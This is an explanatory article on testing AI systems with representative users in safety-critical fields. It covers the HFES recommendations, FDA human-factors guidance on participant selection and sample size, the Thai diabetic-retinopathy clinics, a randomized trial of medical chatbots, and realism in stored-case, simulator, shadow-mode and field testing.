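# Testing AI systems with representative users: realistic trials, informed consent and evidence of equal or better safety

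## What does it mean to test an AI system with its users, and why not test the AI alone?

Testing an AI system with representative users means having the kind of people who will work with the system carry out realistic tasks with its help. The test measures joint performance, the result that the person and the system produce together, rather than what either achieves alone. The practice belongs to human factors, the study of how people interact with complex systems such as cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards. Such testing matters most in driving, flying, medicine and power generation, where mistakes injure people and designers often count on a person to catch the machine's errors.

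The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association of over 3,000 psychologists, engineers and other specialists, sets out the requirement briefly in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, dated October 2023. Its eleven recommendations use the language of a regulation, such as "shall" and "must", but they are not binding. The document is a position of the society's Executive Council, which may take positions and express opinions, according to HFES's *Advocacy and Public Policy*. In 2025 the society put the same recommendations to the US government in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, with the passage on testing almost unchanged.

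### What the society asks for

In the passage, the participants are "a representative set of human users", meaning people who resemble the eventual users in skill, training, experience and limitations. Elsewhere in the statement, HFES gives the reason that the people who use an AI system are generally not the people who built it and are less likely to understand the limits of its training. For example, an engineer testing a colleague's system knows things about it that a nurse on a night shift will not.

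The test setting must also be realistic and vary widely. HFES cites the US National Academies on this point, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists what a realistic "context of use" includes: the users' characteristics, the activities they perform, the division of work between people and machines, the range of situations that can arise, and the wider organisation around them. Variety matters because a single scenario, however realistic, can leave most situations untested.

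HFES mentions informed consent and ethics only briefly, and points to the US Department of Health and Human Services' rules on research with people. Those rules matter because participants in these tests are research subjects. Some sit at the wheel while the automation fails, and others are patients diagnosed with the help of an unproven system.

The most demanding clause applies only to safety-critical uses. For these, HFES wants developers to demonstrate "equivalent or improved safety" compared with manual operation, in which people do the same task without the AI. The demonstration has to cover situations in which the AI is reliable and situations in which it is not, but the wording is unclear about whether the system must match manual operation in each kind of situation or only over the mix of them. When the AI fails, a person must be able to take over before an accident becomes unavoidable.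 HFES includes the time the person needs to regain the attention that people lose while a usually reliable machine does the job for them, decide what to do, and do it.

Recommendation 7 summarizes this for systems that people operate or supervise. It calls for tests in realistic conditions with representative users, and for proof that operators can notice when the AI is performing badly and take control in time, even if their minds have wandered or they are busy with other tasks. The comparison with manual operation appears only in the explanatory text, so a manufacturer could satisfy the wording of the recommendation without showing that the system makes anyone safer.

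Recommendation 11 covers systems that operate alone, such as driverless cars. These must be certified using test data that show they are at least as safe as "experienced, unimpaired humans" in realistic conditions, including hazards. This is a higher standard than matching manual operation, which on the road includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed drivers.

### Three tests that answer different questions

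Testing the AI alone means giving it cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. An operability test checks whether people can work the system, such as whether a nurse can take a usable picture, read the result correctly, spot a wrong result and step in. An outcome test compares how much harm occurs with the system and without it. Most of Recommendation 7 describes an operability test, but its clause on equivalent or improved safety calls for an outcome test.

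Testing the AI alone is cheap, but it doesn't show how well people perform when they use it. Suppose an AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and a doctor working alone misses 10 in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same tumour only once in 200 cases (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), and the pair would be far better than either. But their errors are not independent, because people tend to anchor on the AI's recommendation and then look for information to confirm or reject it, as HFES points out. The doctor is therefore most likely to miss the tumours that the AI missed. In slides on the guardrails, hosted by the US nuclear regulator, HFES adds that people are less aware of the situation when automation is doing the work, so they are worse at taking over. Testing the AI and the doctor separately would reveal neither effect. The National Academies warn that a person with an AI may even do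 worse than the same person without it.

### The Thai eye clinics

The best-known example is Google Health's deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Around 2020, Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's system identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The system already held a CE mark, the European clearance, under rules that dealt mainly with accuracy.

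Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses who used it in eleven Thai clinics. To protect its accuracy, the system rejected any photograph below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Each rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The images also had to be uploaded to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said the clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning, and that patients had been waiting since six.

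Tests on stored images would not have revealed any of this. Part of the fix was simple. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with ungradable images and instead had eye specialists review those images alongside the patient's records.

The National Academies summarize the case by calling the system "unusable" in real clinics, which goes further than the evidence. The system sped up screening when it accepted an image, and Beede told MIT Technology Review of a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. The system was also accurate outside the laboratory. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and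 March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images, and false alarms were about equally rare.

In working clinics, the AI could read eyes at least as well as specialists, while the clinics struggled with lighting, bandwidth and referrals. The case shows why an AI should be tested with its users more clearly than the usual account, in which the AI performs badly. Neither study tested patient outcomes. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues put all the patients they followed through the system and had no comparison group of clinics working without it, so their study could not establish whether fewer people lost their sight.

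### Comparison, chance and working both ways

To answer that kind of question, a study must compare people using the AI with people doing the same task using whatever they would otherwise use. Comparing this year with last year is a weak substitute because staff and patients change too. Comparing clinics that chose the AI with clinics that declined it is also weak, because the willing ones probably differ in money, training or enthusiasm. Random assignment deals with both problems. If chance decides who gets the AI, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of skilled and keen people, and the AI will be the most likely cause of any difference too large to be explained by chance.

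*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then listed what might be wrong and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

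When tested alone, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of action.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave incomplete information. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many users left it out of their final answer. This is partly understandable, since the models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average and only a third of these were right.

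The participants were pretending to be ill, and all three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because it included a control group and a test of the models alone. The control group showed that an ordinary search did better. Without that test, the obvious explanation would have been that the models knew too little medicine.

Bean and colleagues compared separate groups. In a within-subject design, each person instead works both with and without the AI. This compares people with themselves, which matters because they differ widely in skill. Suppose scores have variance σ² in both conditions, and a person's two scores correlate at ρ. Two separate groups of *n* people estimate the AI's effect with variance 2σ²/*n*, whereas *n* people who work both ways estimate it with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. At ρ = 0.6, 40 people working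 both ways give the same precision as two groups of 100.

The drawback of testing the same people twice is that the first session can affect the second. A radiologist may remember the scan, and a driver who has just experienced one failure of the automation will be watching for the next. Researchers can use fresh cases, randomize the order and leave a gap between sessions. This works tolerably well for scans but badly for surprises, because a person's first surprise can't be repeated, so separate groups are safer for testing those.

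Medicine and psychology already do all of this, but evaluators of advanced AI have not yet settled on how to do it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice".

### Should the team be the thing that researchers measure?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that this kind of test should be a normal part of AI research. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, had already argued for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. The argument is that developers improve what benchmarks (standard test sets) measure. Most benchmarks compare an AI alone with a human alone, so developers build substitutes for people and neglect the skills of a good partner, such as asking clarifying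 questions or admitting doubt. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Bansal and others (2021), who found that making an AI more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because the more complex model was harder for people to predict.

Much of their concern is economic. They fear that AI built to replace people will widen inequality and leave people with less power. A reader who doubts this can still accept their safety argument, because it depends on the difference between how AI performs alone and how it performs with people.

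Their proposed first benchmark would compare four ways of fixing real faults in open-source programs: a software developer alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working in turns. Researchers would count the faults fixed, the time taken, and how often people accepted good suggestions and overruled bad ones. They would also test the developers unaided before and after, to see whether working with the AI had changed their skill.

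The usual objection to testing with users is cost. On its page about centaur benchmarks, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists barriers including money, time, poor reproducibility and many AI teams' inexperience in designing experiments. Kulveit and colleagues respond by proposing tiers, with cheap solo benchmarks for screening, stand-ins for users during development, and real participants for systems close to deployment. This does not fit well with the advice of the National Academies, who want user tests before each software update, particularly one that changes how people interact with the system. The two policies differ greatly for a product that changes every few weeks. In safety-critical work the Academies have the better case, because results from one version may not hold for the next.

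A deeper objection is that the human share of the work is shrinking, so tests of human–AI teams measure an arrangement that is disappearing. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews a large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI deciding together did worse than the AI alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study of radiologists and another of physicians with the same pattern. If people mostly make decisions worse, it may be sensible to remove them. Kulveit and colleagues do not address this objection. The closest they come is citing Anthropic's Economic Index, which classed 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. That figure describes how customers use one company's models, and is weak evidence about cockpits or hospital wards.

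*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on human, engine and mixed play in chess, offers a partial reply. It concludes that the human contribution can move to a different part of the task as machines improve, and need not disappear. Chess has fixed rules and losing a game isn't fatal, so this is at most a hint. More usefully, the review concludes that showing a real gain from teamwork requires testing the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The finding that people make an AI perform worse came from such comparisons, so anyone who wants to remove the doctor on those grounds needs joint tests to justify it.

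For safety, how much the human does also matters less than when they do it. If a car drives itself nearly all the time and hands back control when it meets something it cannot handle, the driver has to take over at the worst moments, with the least practice. Recommendation 7 addresses those moments. If the manufacturer removes the driver, Recommendation 11 applies instead, and the car has to match experienced, unimpaired drivers on its own.

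## Who counts as a representative user, and how many are needed?

The person who has to catch an AI's mistake may be a specialist, a trainee or a patient with failing eyesight, and some of them will catch it more often than others. A test with the wrong participants can give precise results that don't apply to the people who will use the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may be sold in the United States, gives device makers detailed recommendations for avoiding this problem in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The recommendations are not legally binding, and most of the examples involve equipment such as infusion pumps and glucose meters, but the method also works for AI with some additions.

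### From a list of users to a sample

Suppose a company has built an AI system that recommends insulin doses. The company starts by listing everyone who will use the system: nurses on hospital wards, adults who treat themselves at home, teenagers, parents of small children, and the technician who connects it to the hospital's records. The technician, who is easy to forget, is on the list because the FDA includes people who install, clean, maintain or repair a device among its possible users.

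The company then sorts these people into user groups. Users belong in different groups if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways likely to affect how they use it. The FDA separates professionals from lay people and adults from children. A nurse who has seen hundreds of patients' doses may judge a recommendation differently from a father who has seen only his daughter's.

People within a group still differ, so the company has to decide which differences could change the result. The FDA lists fourteen characteristics, from dexterity to willingness to learn a new device, and advises manufacturers to concentrate on those most likely to affect how people use the product. For an insulin system, eyesight and touch are among the most important, because diabetes can damage the retina and the nerves in the fingers. The FDA also wants participants to live in the United States, partly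 because units of measurement differ between countries. In one of its hypothetical examples, Americans type patients' weights in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. If the device calculates doses by weight, each patient gets 2.2 times the right amount.

Experience with AI is another relevant user trait, which the FDA's list covers only loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining the target population by whether people are new to AI or used to it, as well as by whether they are novices or experts in the work. The effect of AI experience on the result is hard to predict. A newcomer may not realize that a confident recommendation can be wrong, while someone who has watched the system be right for six months may have stopped checking. A test with only newcomers cannot detect the second problem. One remedy is to bring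 the same people back several times. *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices* did this with 25 healthcare professionals, who used a new infusion pump and an existing one. This design measures how performance changes with practice and how much users differ.

Fatigue is different because it varies within one person. The company needs to recruit nurses who work nights and test some of them at the end of a shift.

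Covering every combination of traits quickly becomes impossible, since five traits with two levels each already make 32 combinations. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* used 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China. They were divided by type of hospital, department (three kinds) and whether they had more than eight years' experience, which makes 12 combinations, or one nurse for each if they were spread evenly. The variety in such a sample helps in finding problems. The sample can't show that junior nurses in intensive care make more mistakes, because the difference might be due to one person.

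Recruiters then screen the candidates. *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy* tested a new kind of syringe and accepted only nurses who had a degree and experience of giving drugs into a vein, had never handled the syringe, and had no financial tie to its maker or distributor. These criteria are sensible, but screening can be too strict. If the insulin company accepts only people who are "comfortable with technology", it excludes the patients most likely to struggle.

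Participants also need the same training that real users will get, or none if most users will get none. The FDA considers a test invalid if the training differs. It also wants a gap between training and testing, sometimes an hour and sometimes a day or more, because people forget.

Finally, the company should report how many people it invited, how many refused or dropped out, and which kinds of user are missing. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state the population, task and AI system for which they expect a finding to hold. Groups are sometimes left out for poor reasons. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology describes New York City's law on auditing automated hiring tools for bias, which covers race, ethnicity and sex but not disability. When advocates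 asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Companies can be tempted to leave people with disabilities out of user tests for similar reasons, since they can take longer to recruit and may need a different room, schedule or set of instructions.

### Developers, volunteers, students and online workers

Developers cost the least to recruit but are usually the worst participants, because they know what the system is supposed to do. The FDA advises against using a manufacturer's own employees in the final test, except in the rare case where all the users are employees, such as specialized service staff. Developers are still useful in early trials, where they can find crashes and missing buttons before anyone pays nurses to take part.

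Informed consent makes every participant a volunteer, and people who agree to test an AI system are probably more curious about it, or less busy, than those who decline. If the busiest nurses decline, and they are also the ones who would accept a dose the system suggests without checking it, the system will look safer than it is. Researchers can't remove this bias, but they can reduce it by inviting people at random from the staff list instead of putting up a poster, and by holding sessions during paid working hours. They can also compare the age and experience of those who accepted and those who refused.

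Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, complain that evaluations of AI too often rely only on "Mechanical Turkers", people who do small paid tasks through Amazon's online marketplace. They accept students or members of the public for studying how novices learn a task, but consider it "absolutely necessary" to include experienced operators. Experienced operators have some idea of what the AI should have recommended, so they may reject bad advice that a student would follow, but they may also reject good advice. Researchers therefore can't test only students and adjust the results by assuming that professionals would have done better.

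Online workers and other members of the public are acceptable test users when the system is for the public, so Bean and colleagues were right to test medical chatbots with ordinary adults. When students stand in for patients, researchers learn more if the students fail than if they succeed. If healthy 21-year-olds can't read the dose on the screen, patients with damaged retinas won't be able to either, but if the students can read it, the company still has to test the system with patients.

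Professionals can also be unrepresentative if they are more skilled than most. How a hospital's leading diabetes specialist uses a system is a poor guide to how a newly qualified nurse will use it at four in the morning. Mistaken assumptions about how ordinary airline pilots would react to a fault contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Finding problems and measuring them

The number of participants needed depends on whether the researchers want to find problems or measure how often they occur. Researchers can find a problem only if at least one participant runs into it. If the problem affects a share *p* of users, a participant chosen at random doesn't run into it with probability 1 − *p*. If participants don't influence one another, the probability that none of the *n* participants runs into it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

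| Participants | Problem affects 10% of users | Problem affects 5% | Problem affects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 15 | 79% | 54% | 14% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 26% |
| 60 | more than 99% | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | more than 99% | more than 99% | 95% |

A test with 15 users will probably reveal a problem that affects one user in ten. It has only a slightly better than even chance of revealing one that affects one in twenty, and it will most likely miss one that affects one in a hundred, which would be 10,000 people in a system with a million users.

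The formula also assumes that the researchers recognize the problem when it happens. With a pump this is often easy, because the participant presses the wrong button or asks for help. With AI, the most dangerous error can look like normal use, for example when the AI recommends the wrong dose and the participant accepts it and moves on. To detect this error, the researchers have to know the right dose and include cases in which the AI gets it wrong, because adding participants won't reveal the problem if the test has no such cases.

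Using an average value of *p* across all problems makes a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose half the problems each affect 50% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is 26%, and with that average the formula predicts that 15 people will find 99% of the problems. In fact they will find nearly all the common ones but only about a quarter of the rare ones, or 63% overall.

Small samples are reasonable while a design is changing. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that 62366-2, an international standard for medical device usability, suggests five to eight people for tests during development. *Exploring Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System for Cancer Care* used six, partly to save time and money. A team that tests six people, fixes what it finds and tests six more will improve its product. But the results are weak evidence of safety, because a sample that small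 can easily miss even a problem that affects one user in ten.

Measuring a difference in safety takes far more people. A study needs roughly 2,300 people in each of two groups to detect a fall in the rate of serious errors from 2% to 1%. This assumes that each person does the task once and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, recommend small studies aimed at particular questions. They argue that if ten participants show no clear gain from an AI system, something is very wrong with its design. In their example, 18 operators of an air-defence radar plane tested a redesigned workstation. Their results were notably better than the archived results for the old interface, although they had practised for only about five hours on the new one and for hundreds of hours on the old. This advice is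 good for detecting large benefits that appear in nearly every use, but it doesn't help with rare harms. If an error affects one user in fifty, a sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including anyone affected.

### The FDA's minimum of 15

For the final test before a device goes on sale, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. If the insulin company has four groups, it needs at least 60 people. The FDA may expect more for some types of device.

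These participants perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. The FDA selects tasks by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is, because manufacturers can rarely predict how often people will make a given mistake. Observers watch without helping, then interview the participants about what went wrong. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people start flushing an infusion line while the patient is still attached to it. Two others avoid the error but say the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake in the next test.

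The number 15 comes from a study of computer software. Faulkner, in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), tested 60 people and drew random sets from them to see how many of the problems a smaller test would have found. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. According to the table the FDA reproduces, sets of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the set size to 30 added only two percentage points to the average.

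Those figures look much better than the ones the formula gives, mainly because Faulkner could count only problems that were already known. A problem that affects 1% of users has a 45% chance of turning up among 60 people, so more than half of such problems would have been missed. So Faulkner's study shows that 15 people find most of what 60 people find, in one piece of software. The FDA, which calls 15 a "practical minimum", concedes that the assumptions behind published estimates of sample size don't hold in the real world.

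Critics have mostly objected to setting a fixed number. In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues reviewed the FDA's figure. According to *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy*, they hold that no set number of users guarantees a reliable test, and that the right number depends on how well the participants reveal problems. A manufacturer following this approach would look at the early results before deciding when to stop. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective* weighed the cost of extra participants against the manufacturer's expected losses from errors the test missed. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, data from the first 20 participants gave an optimal sample of 100. That calculation counts only the manufacturer's losses, and counting all the harm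 to patients would probably give a larger number.

A test with 15 people also cannot show that errors are rare. If 18% of users would get a critical task wrong, all 15 participants would still get it right about one time in twenty (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05), so a flawless test does not rule out an error rate that high. To rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the company would need 299 people in a row without a mistake. For a rate of one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000.

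The FDA regards these tests as a way to find flaws and understand their causes, not to measure how often errors happen, so it does not ask manufacturers to prove a low error rate from them. According to Israelski in *Lessons Learned from Medical Device User Interface Design*, manufacturers used to set targets, for example that 90% of first-time users would program a pump in under five minutes. Some then claimed to have beaten the target without explaining the failures they had seen. If one user in ten gives a lethal dose, the manufacturer needs to know why, even if the test met its target.

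This works well when a redesign can remove the error, but some errors remain after any redesign. In another of the FDA's examples, people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because changing the design would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. Failing to check an AI's recommendation may often be an error of this kind, with users accepting the answer even though they know the AI can be wrong. Whether that risk is acceptable depends heavily on how often users fail to check and how often the AI is wrong when they do, and a test with 15 people cannot establish either rate.

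### What the FDA changed in 2026

In August 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance as *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the first revision in ten years. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations are unchanged, including tests with representative users from each group. The consultancy Research Collective lists the three changes that the FDA records: new definitions, a revised section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix that outlined a report. None of these changes concerns sample size.

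A companion document from May 2026, which covers what manufacturers should send to the FDA, may matter more for AI. Officials explained it at a public meeting, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Even a device with critical tasks may not need new test data in its application if its interface is simple, has a history of safe use and already has adequate safeguards. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, says this may ease the burden for some applications, but warns the FDA may look more closely at the same information during inspections. She also thinks more devices may need a test, because human factors now come up in every review. She advises companies to have their results ready even if they don't submit them, because in her firm's experience FDA reviewers expect to see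 them.

One example from the meeting is software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface alone, the FDA asks only for a short statement that the change does not affect how people use the device. That claim is doubtful for AI, given Bansal and others' finding about more accurate models. An algorithm that misses different lesions changes what the doctor has to catch, and one that misses fewer may lead the doctor to look less carefully. The FDA stresses that its categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, and that manufacturers must still decide under their own procedures when to test. A careful company would test such an update with users, but the FDA might never see the results.

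### Should the sample mirror the users or favour those at risk?

A representative sample, in the natural sense of the word, has the same mix of ages, skills and disabilities as the people who will use the system. It gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. Testers can instead recruit extra people from the groups most likely to be harmed. The FDA combines the two approaches. Its minimum of 15 participants applies to every user group, however small, so a group that makes up 2% of users may supply a quarter of the sample. Within each group, the FDA wants the participants to reflect the real users as closely as possible.

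There is a strong case for deliberately recruiting people at risk when the aim is to find problems. Suppose 10% of the insulin system's users have poor eyesight, half of those misread the dose, and nobody else does. The problem then affects 5% of all users, so a random sample of 15 has a 54% chance of including someone who misreads the dose. If the company recruits five people with poor eyesight among the 15, the chance rises to 97%.

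Recruiting extra people from a small group distorts the overall error rate unless the researchers correct for it. Suppose people with poor eyesight are 10% of users and make a dangerous error 20% of the time, while everyone else makes one 2% of the time. A sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 11%. Weighting each group by its share of all users gives the correct figure of 3.8% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%).

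In this example, the correction barely affects the precision of the overall error rate. With 200 participants, a sample that mirrors the users has 20 people with poor eyesight, and the standard error of their error rate (its typical distance from the truth) is about 9 percentage points. With 100 people from each group, it falls to 4 points, so the company learns much more about the people at greatest risk. The standard error of the overall rate is 1.3 points with either sample. The overall rate would lose more precision if the two groups had similar error rates.

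At the National Academies' workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued for choosing which risks to study based on their possible effect on vulnerable people and large groups, not on how easy they are to measure. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face asked for separate results for different groups, which are essential here because reporting only the 3.8% would hide the 20%.

Favouring people at risk requires knowing who they are. The company may think its most experienced nurses are safe, and so not recruit extra ones, when they have in fact stopped checking the doses. It may also have the weights wrong. If 20% of users have poor eyesight rather than 10%, the true overall rate is 5.6%. The best plan is therefore to choose part of the sample at random from all users and add people from the groups that already cause concern.

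If a company decides not to design a product for people with a particular limitation, the FDA also lets it state on the label what abilities a user needs. But a label won't stop someone with poor eyesight from using an insulin system at home, so people with the limitation belong in the test unless something actually keeps them from using the product.

Recruiting only users also leaves out people who are affected by the system but never use it. On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse may use the AI to decide a patient's dose. If the AI gives poor recommendations for patients with kidney disease, the company needs extra cases involving those patients, because choosing different nurses won't make up for leaving them out.

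## How realistic must the test be, and can simulated users stand in for people?

A nurse who notices an AI's wrong insulin dose in a quiet test room may miss the same error on a crowded ward. A more realistic test is more likely to reveal this, but it costs more and puts real patients at greater risk from the AI's mistakes. Developers can therefore start with stored cases, fix the problems they find, and expose people to more risk only as the evidence improves.

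### From stored cases to live patients

The cheapest test with users shows them past cases and the AI's advice on a screen. It can't harm the patients, whose treatment is over, and researchers often know the right answers, such as which scans turned out to show cancer. All participants can work through the same cases with and without the AI. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, which surveys decision-support algorithms in medicine, treats people's responses to the tool as the part of a study that best predicts success in practice. By that standard, a study of 20 doctors reading old scans with an AI provides better evidence than a test of the AI alone on a million scans. But the test can't show whether a doctor in a busy clinic would look at the advice or have time to question it.

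A simulator adds time pressure and requires people to act. A pilot in a simulated cockpit has to take over while the aircraft keeps descending, and a nurse in a simulated ward has to treat a mannequin whose condition is getting worse. Researchers can stage the same emergency for 50 people, even one too dangerous to stage any other way. Participants risk little more than nausea or distress. However, a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include, and participants know that no lives are at stake.

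In shadow mode, the AI runs in a real workplace but nobody there acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a test in Britain's National Health Service. The AI read patients' X-rays, the hospital hid the results from radiologists and other clinicians, and the researchers reviewed them afterwards. They used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* points out that shadow mode exposes the AI to the real mix of patients and to differences in how staff take images. The guide also recommends that developers test the system on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before anyone uses it.

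The X-ray researchers note that shadow mode removes the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It also makes that bias impossible to measure. Suppose doctors miss 10 tumours in 100, and the hidden AI flagged 6 of those 10. The hospital can't conclude that using the AI would have meant six fewer missed tumours, because doctors might have dismissed some of the alerts. They might also have looked less carefully at scans the AI called clear and missed tumours they now catch. Because shadow mode tests the AI on realistic cases but without users, a simulator provides better evidence of how well users and the AI perform together, even though its patients aren't real.

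In a silent trial, or shadow mode, doctors don't see the AI's output, so it can't mislead them, but it may also detect a dangerous illness without alerting anyone who could treat it. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this as a problem for informed consent. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and others, which found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in what researchers call them and how they report them. A manufacturer's statement that its system passed a silent trial means little unless it also says how long the trial ran, which patients it included and what counted as passing.

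The next step is limited supervised use, in which a few people act on the AI's advice with real patients while someone watches for harm and can stop the study. The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers this stage. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the guideline focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

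The DECIDE-AI checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces and uses to score published studies, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended users, current practice without the AI, and where the system fits into a patient's care. They should also consider giving the number of users in the summary as well as the number of patients, because a study with 2,000 patients and three doctors has a large sample for judging the AI but a sample of only three for judging how doctors work with it. A study can follow DECIDE-AI and still have a weak design, but full reporting makes the weakness easier to see.

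Early supervised use can reveal that nurses misread an alert or that the system adds ten minutes to each appointment, but it usually involves too few patients to show whether the system reduces harm. That takes a randomized field trial, in which researchers randomly assign the AI to some patients, staff or hospitals and record what happens to the patients. Such a trial carries the most risk, because a harmful system can injure many people before the difference becomes clear. *AI as an intervention* notes that these trials are also expensive and argues that developers should first learn what they can from silent trials and existing data. Few developers get as far as testing on live patients. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which prospective clinical trials supported fewer than 10% of the AI devices that the FDA had approved.

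Two other guidelines cover these larger trials, SPIRIT-AI for the plan and CONSORT-AI for the final report. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains the division and advises researchers to record from the beginning how clinicians review and override the AI's recommendations, without waiting to establish its accuracy. This is good advice because an awkward way of presenting a recommendation is much easier to change before a trial in 20 hospitals than during one.

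### Which parts of real work change the result?

A test can't reproduce everything about a hospital or a cockpit, so researchers have to choose the features most likely to affect whether people check the AI and can take over from it. *TRIAGE* lists time pressure, interruptions and incomplete information among the reasons AI may do worse in clinics than on stored cases. These conditions also affect the user. A nurse with six patients waiting may not take the time to check a recommended dose, because skipping the check usually has no consequences. An interruption can make the nurse forget which parts of the recommendation still need checking.

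Long, uneventful shifts are harder to reproduce. A participant in a 40-minute session expects something to happen. On real night shifts, the AI may give good advice for weeks, and people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes. The FDA's recommended gap between training and testing can be as short as an hour, while months may pass between a nurse's training and the AI's first serious error.

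Being watched probably makes most people more careful, and a new tool can make them more enthusiastic. In an example from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, participants do better at first because they are excited about the AI, but the study ends before the excitement wears off. Researchers can reduce both effects by running the test longer, relying on computer logs instead of an observer, and comparing the first weeks with the last.

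The effect of real consequences is less predictable. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their written medical scenarios left out the urgency and stress of being ill. Fear might make people describe their symptoms more carefully or accept the first reassuring answer. The researchers recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once chatbots succeed with written scenarios, which avoids exposing sick people to systems that fail with healthy ones.

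A quiet test room helps people working without the AI as well as those using it, so the comparison is misleading only if realism affects one group more than the other. For example, nurses might make dangerous errors in 4% of cases with the AI and 6% without it in a quiet room, but 12% with it and 10% without it on a busy ward. The quiet test would then favour using the AI, even though it would lead to more errors on the ward. An artificial test could also understate the AI's benefit, because tired people may have more to gain from help.

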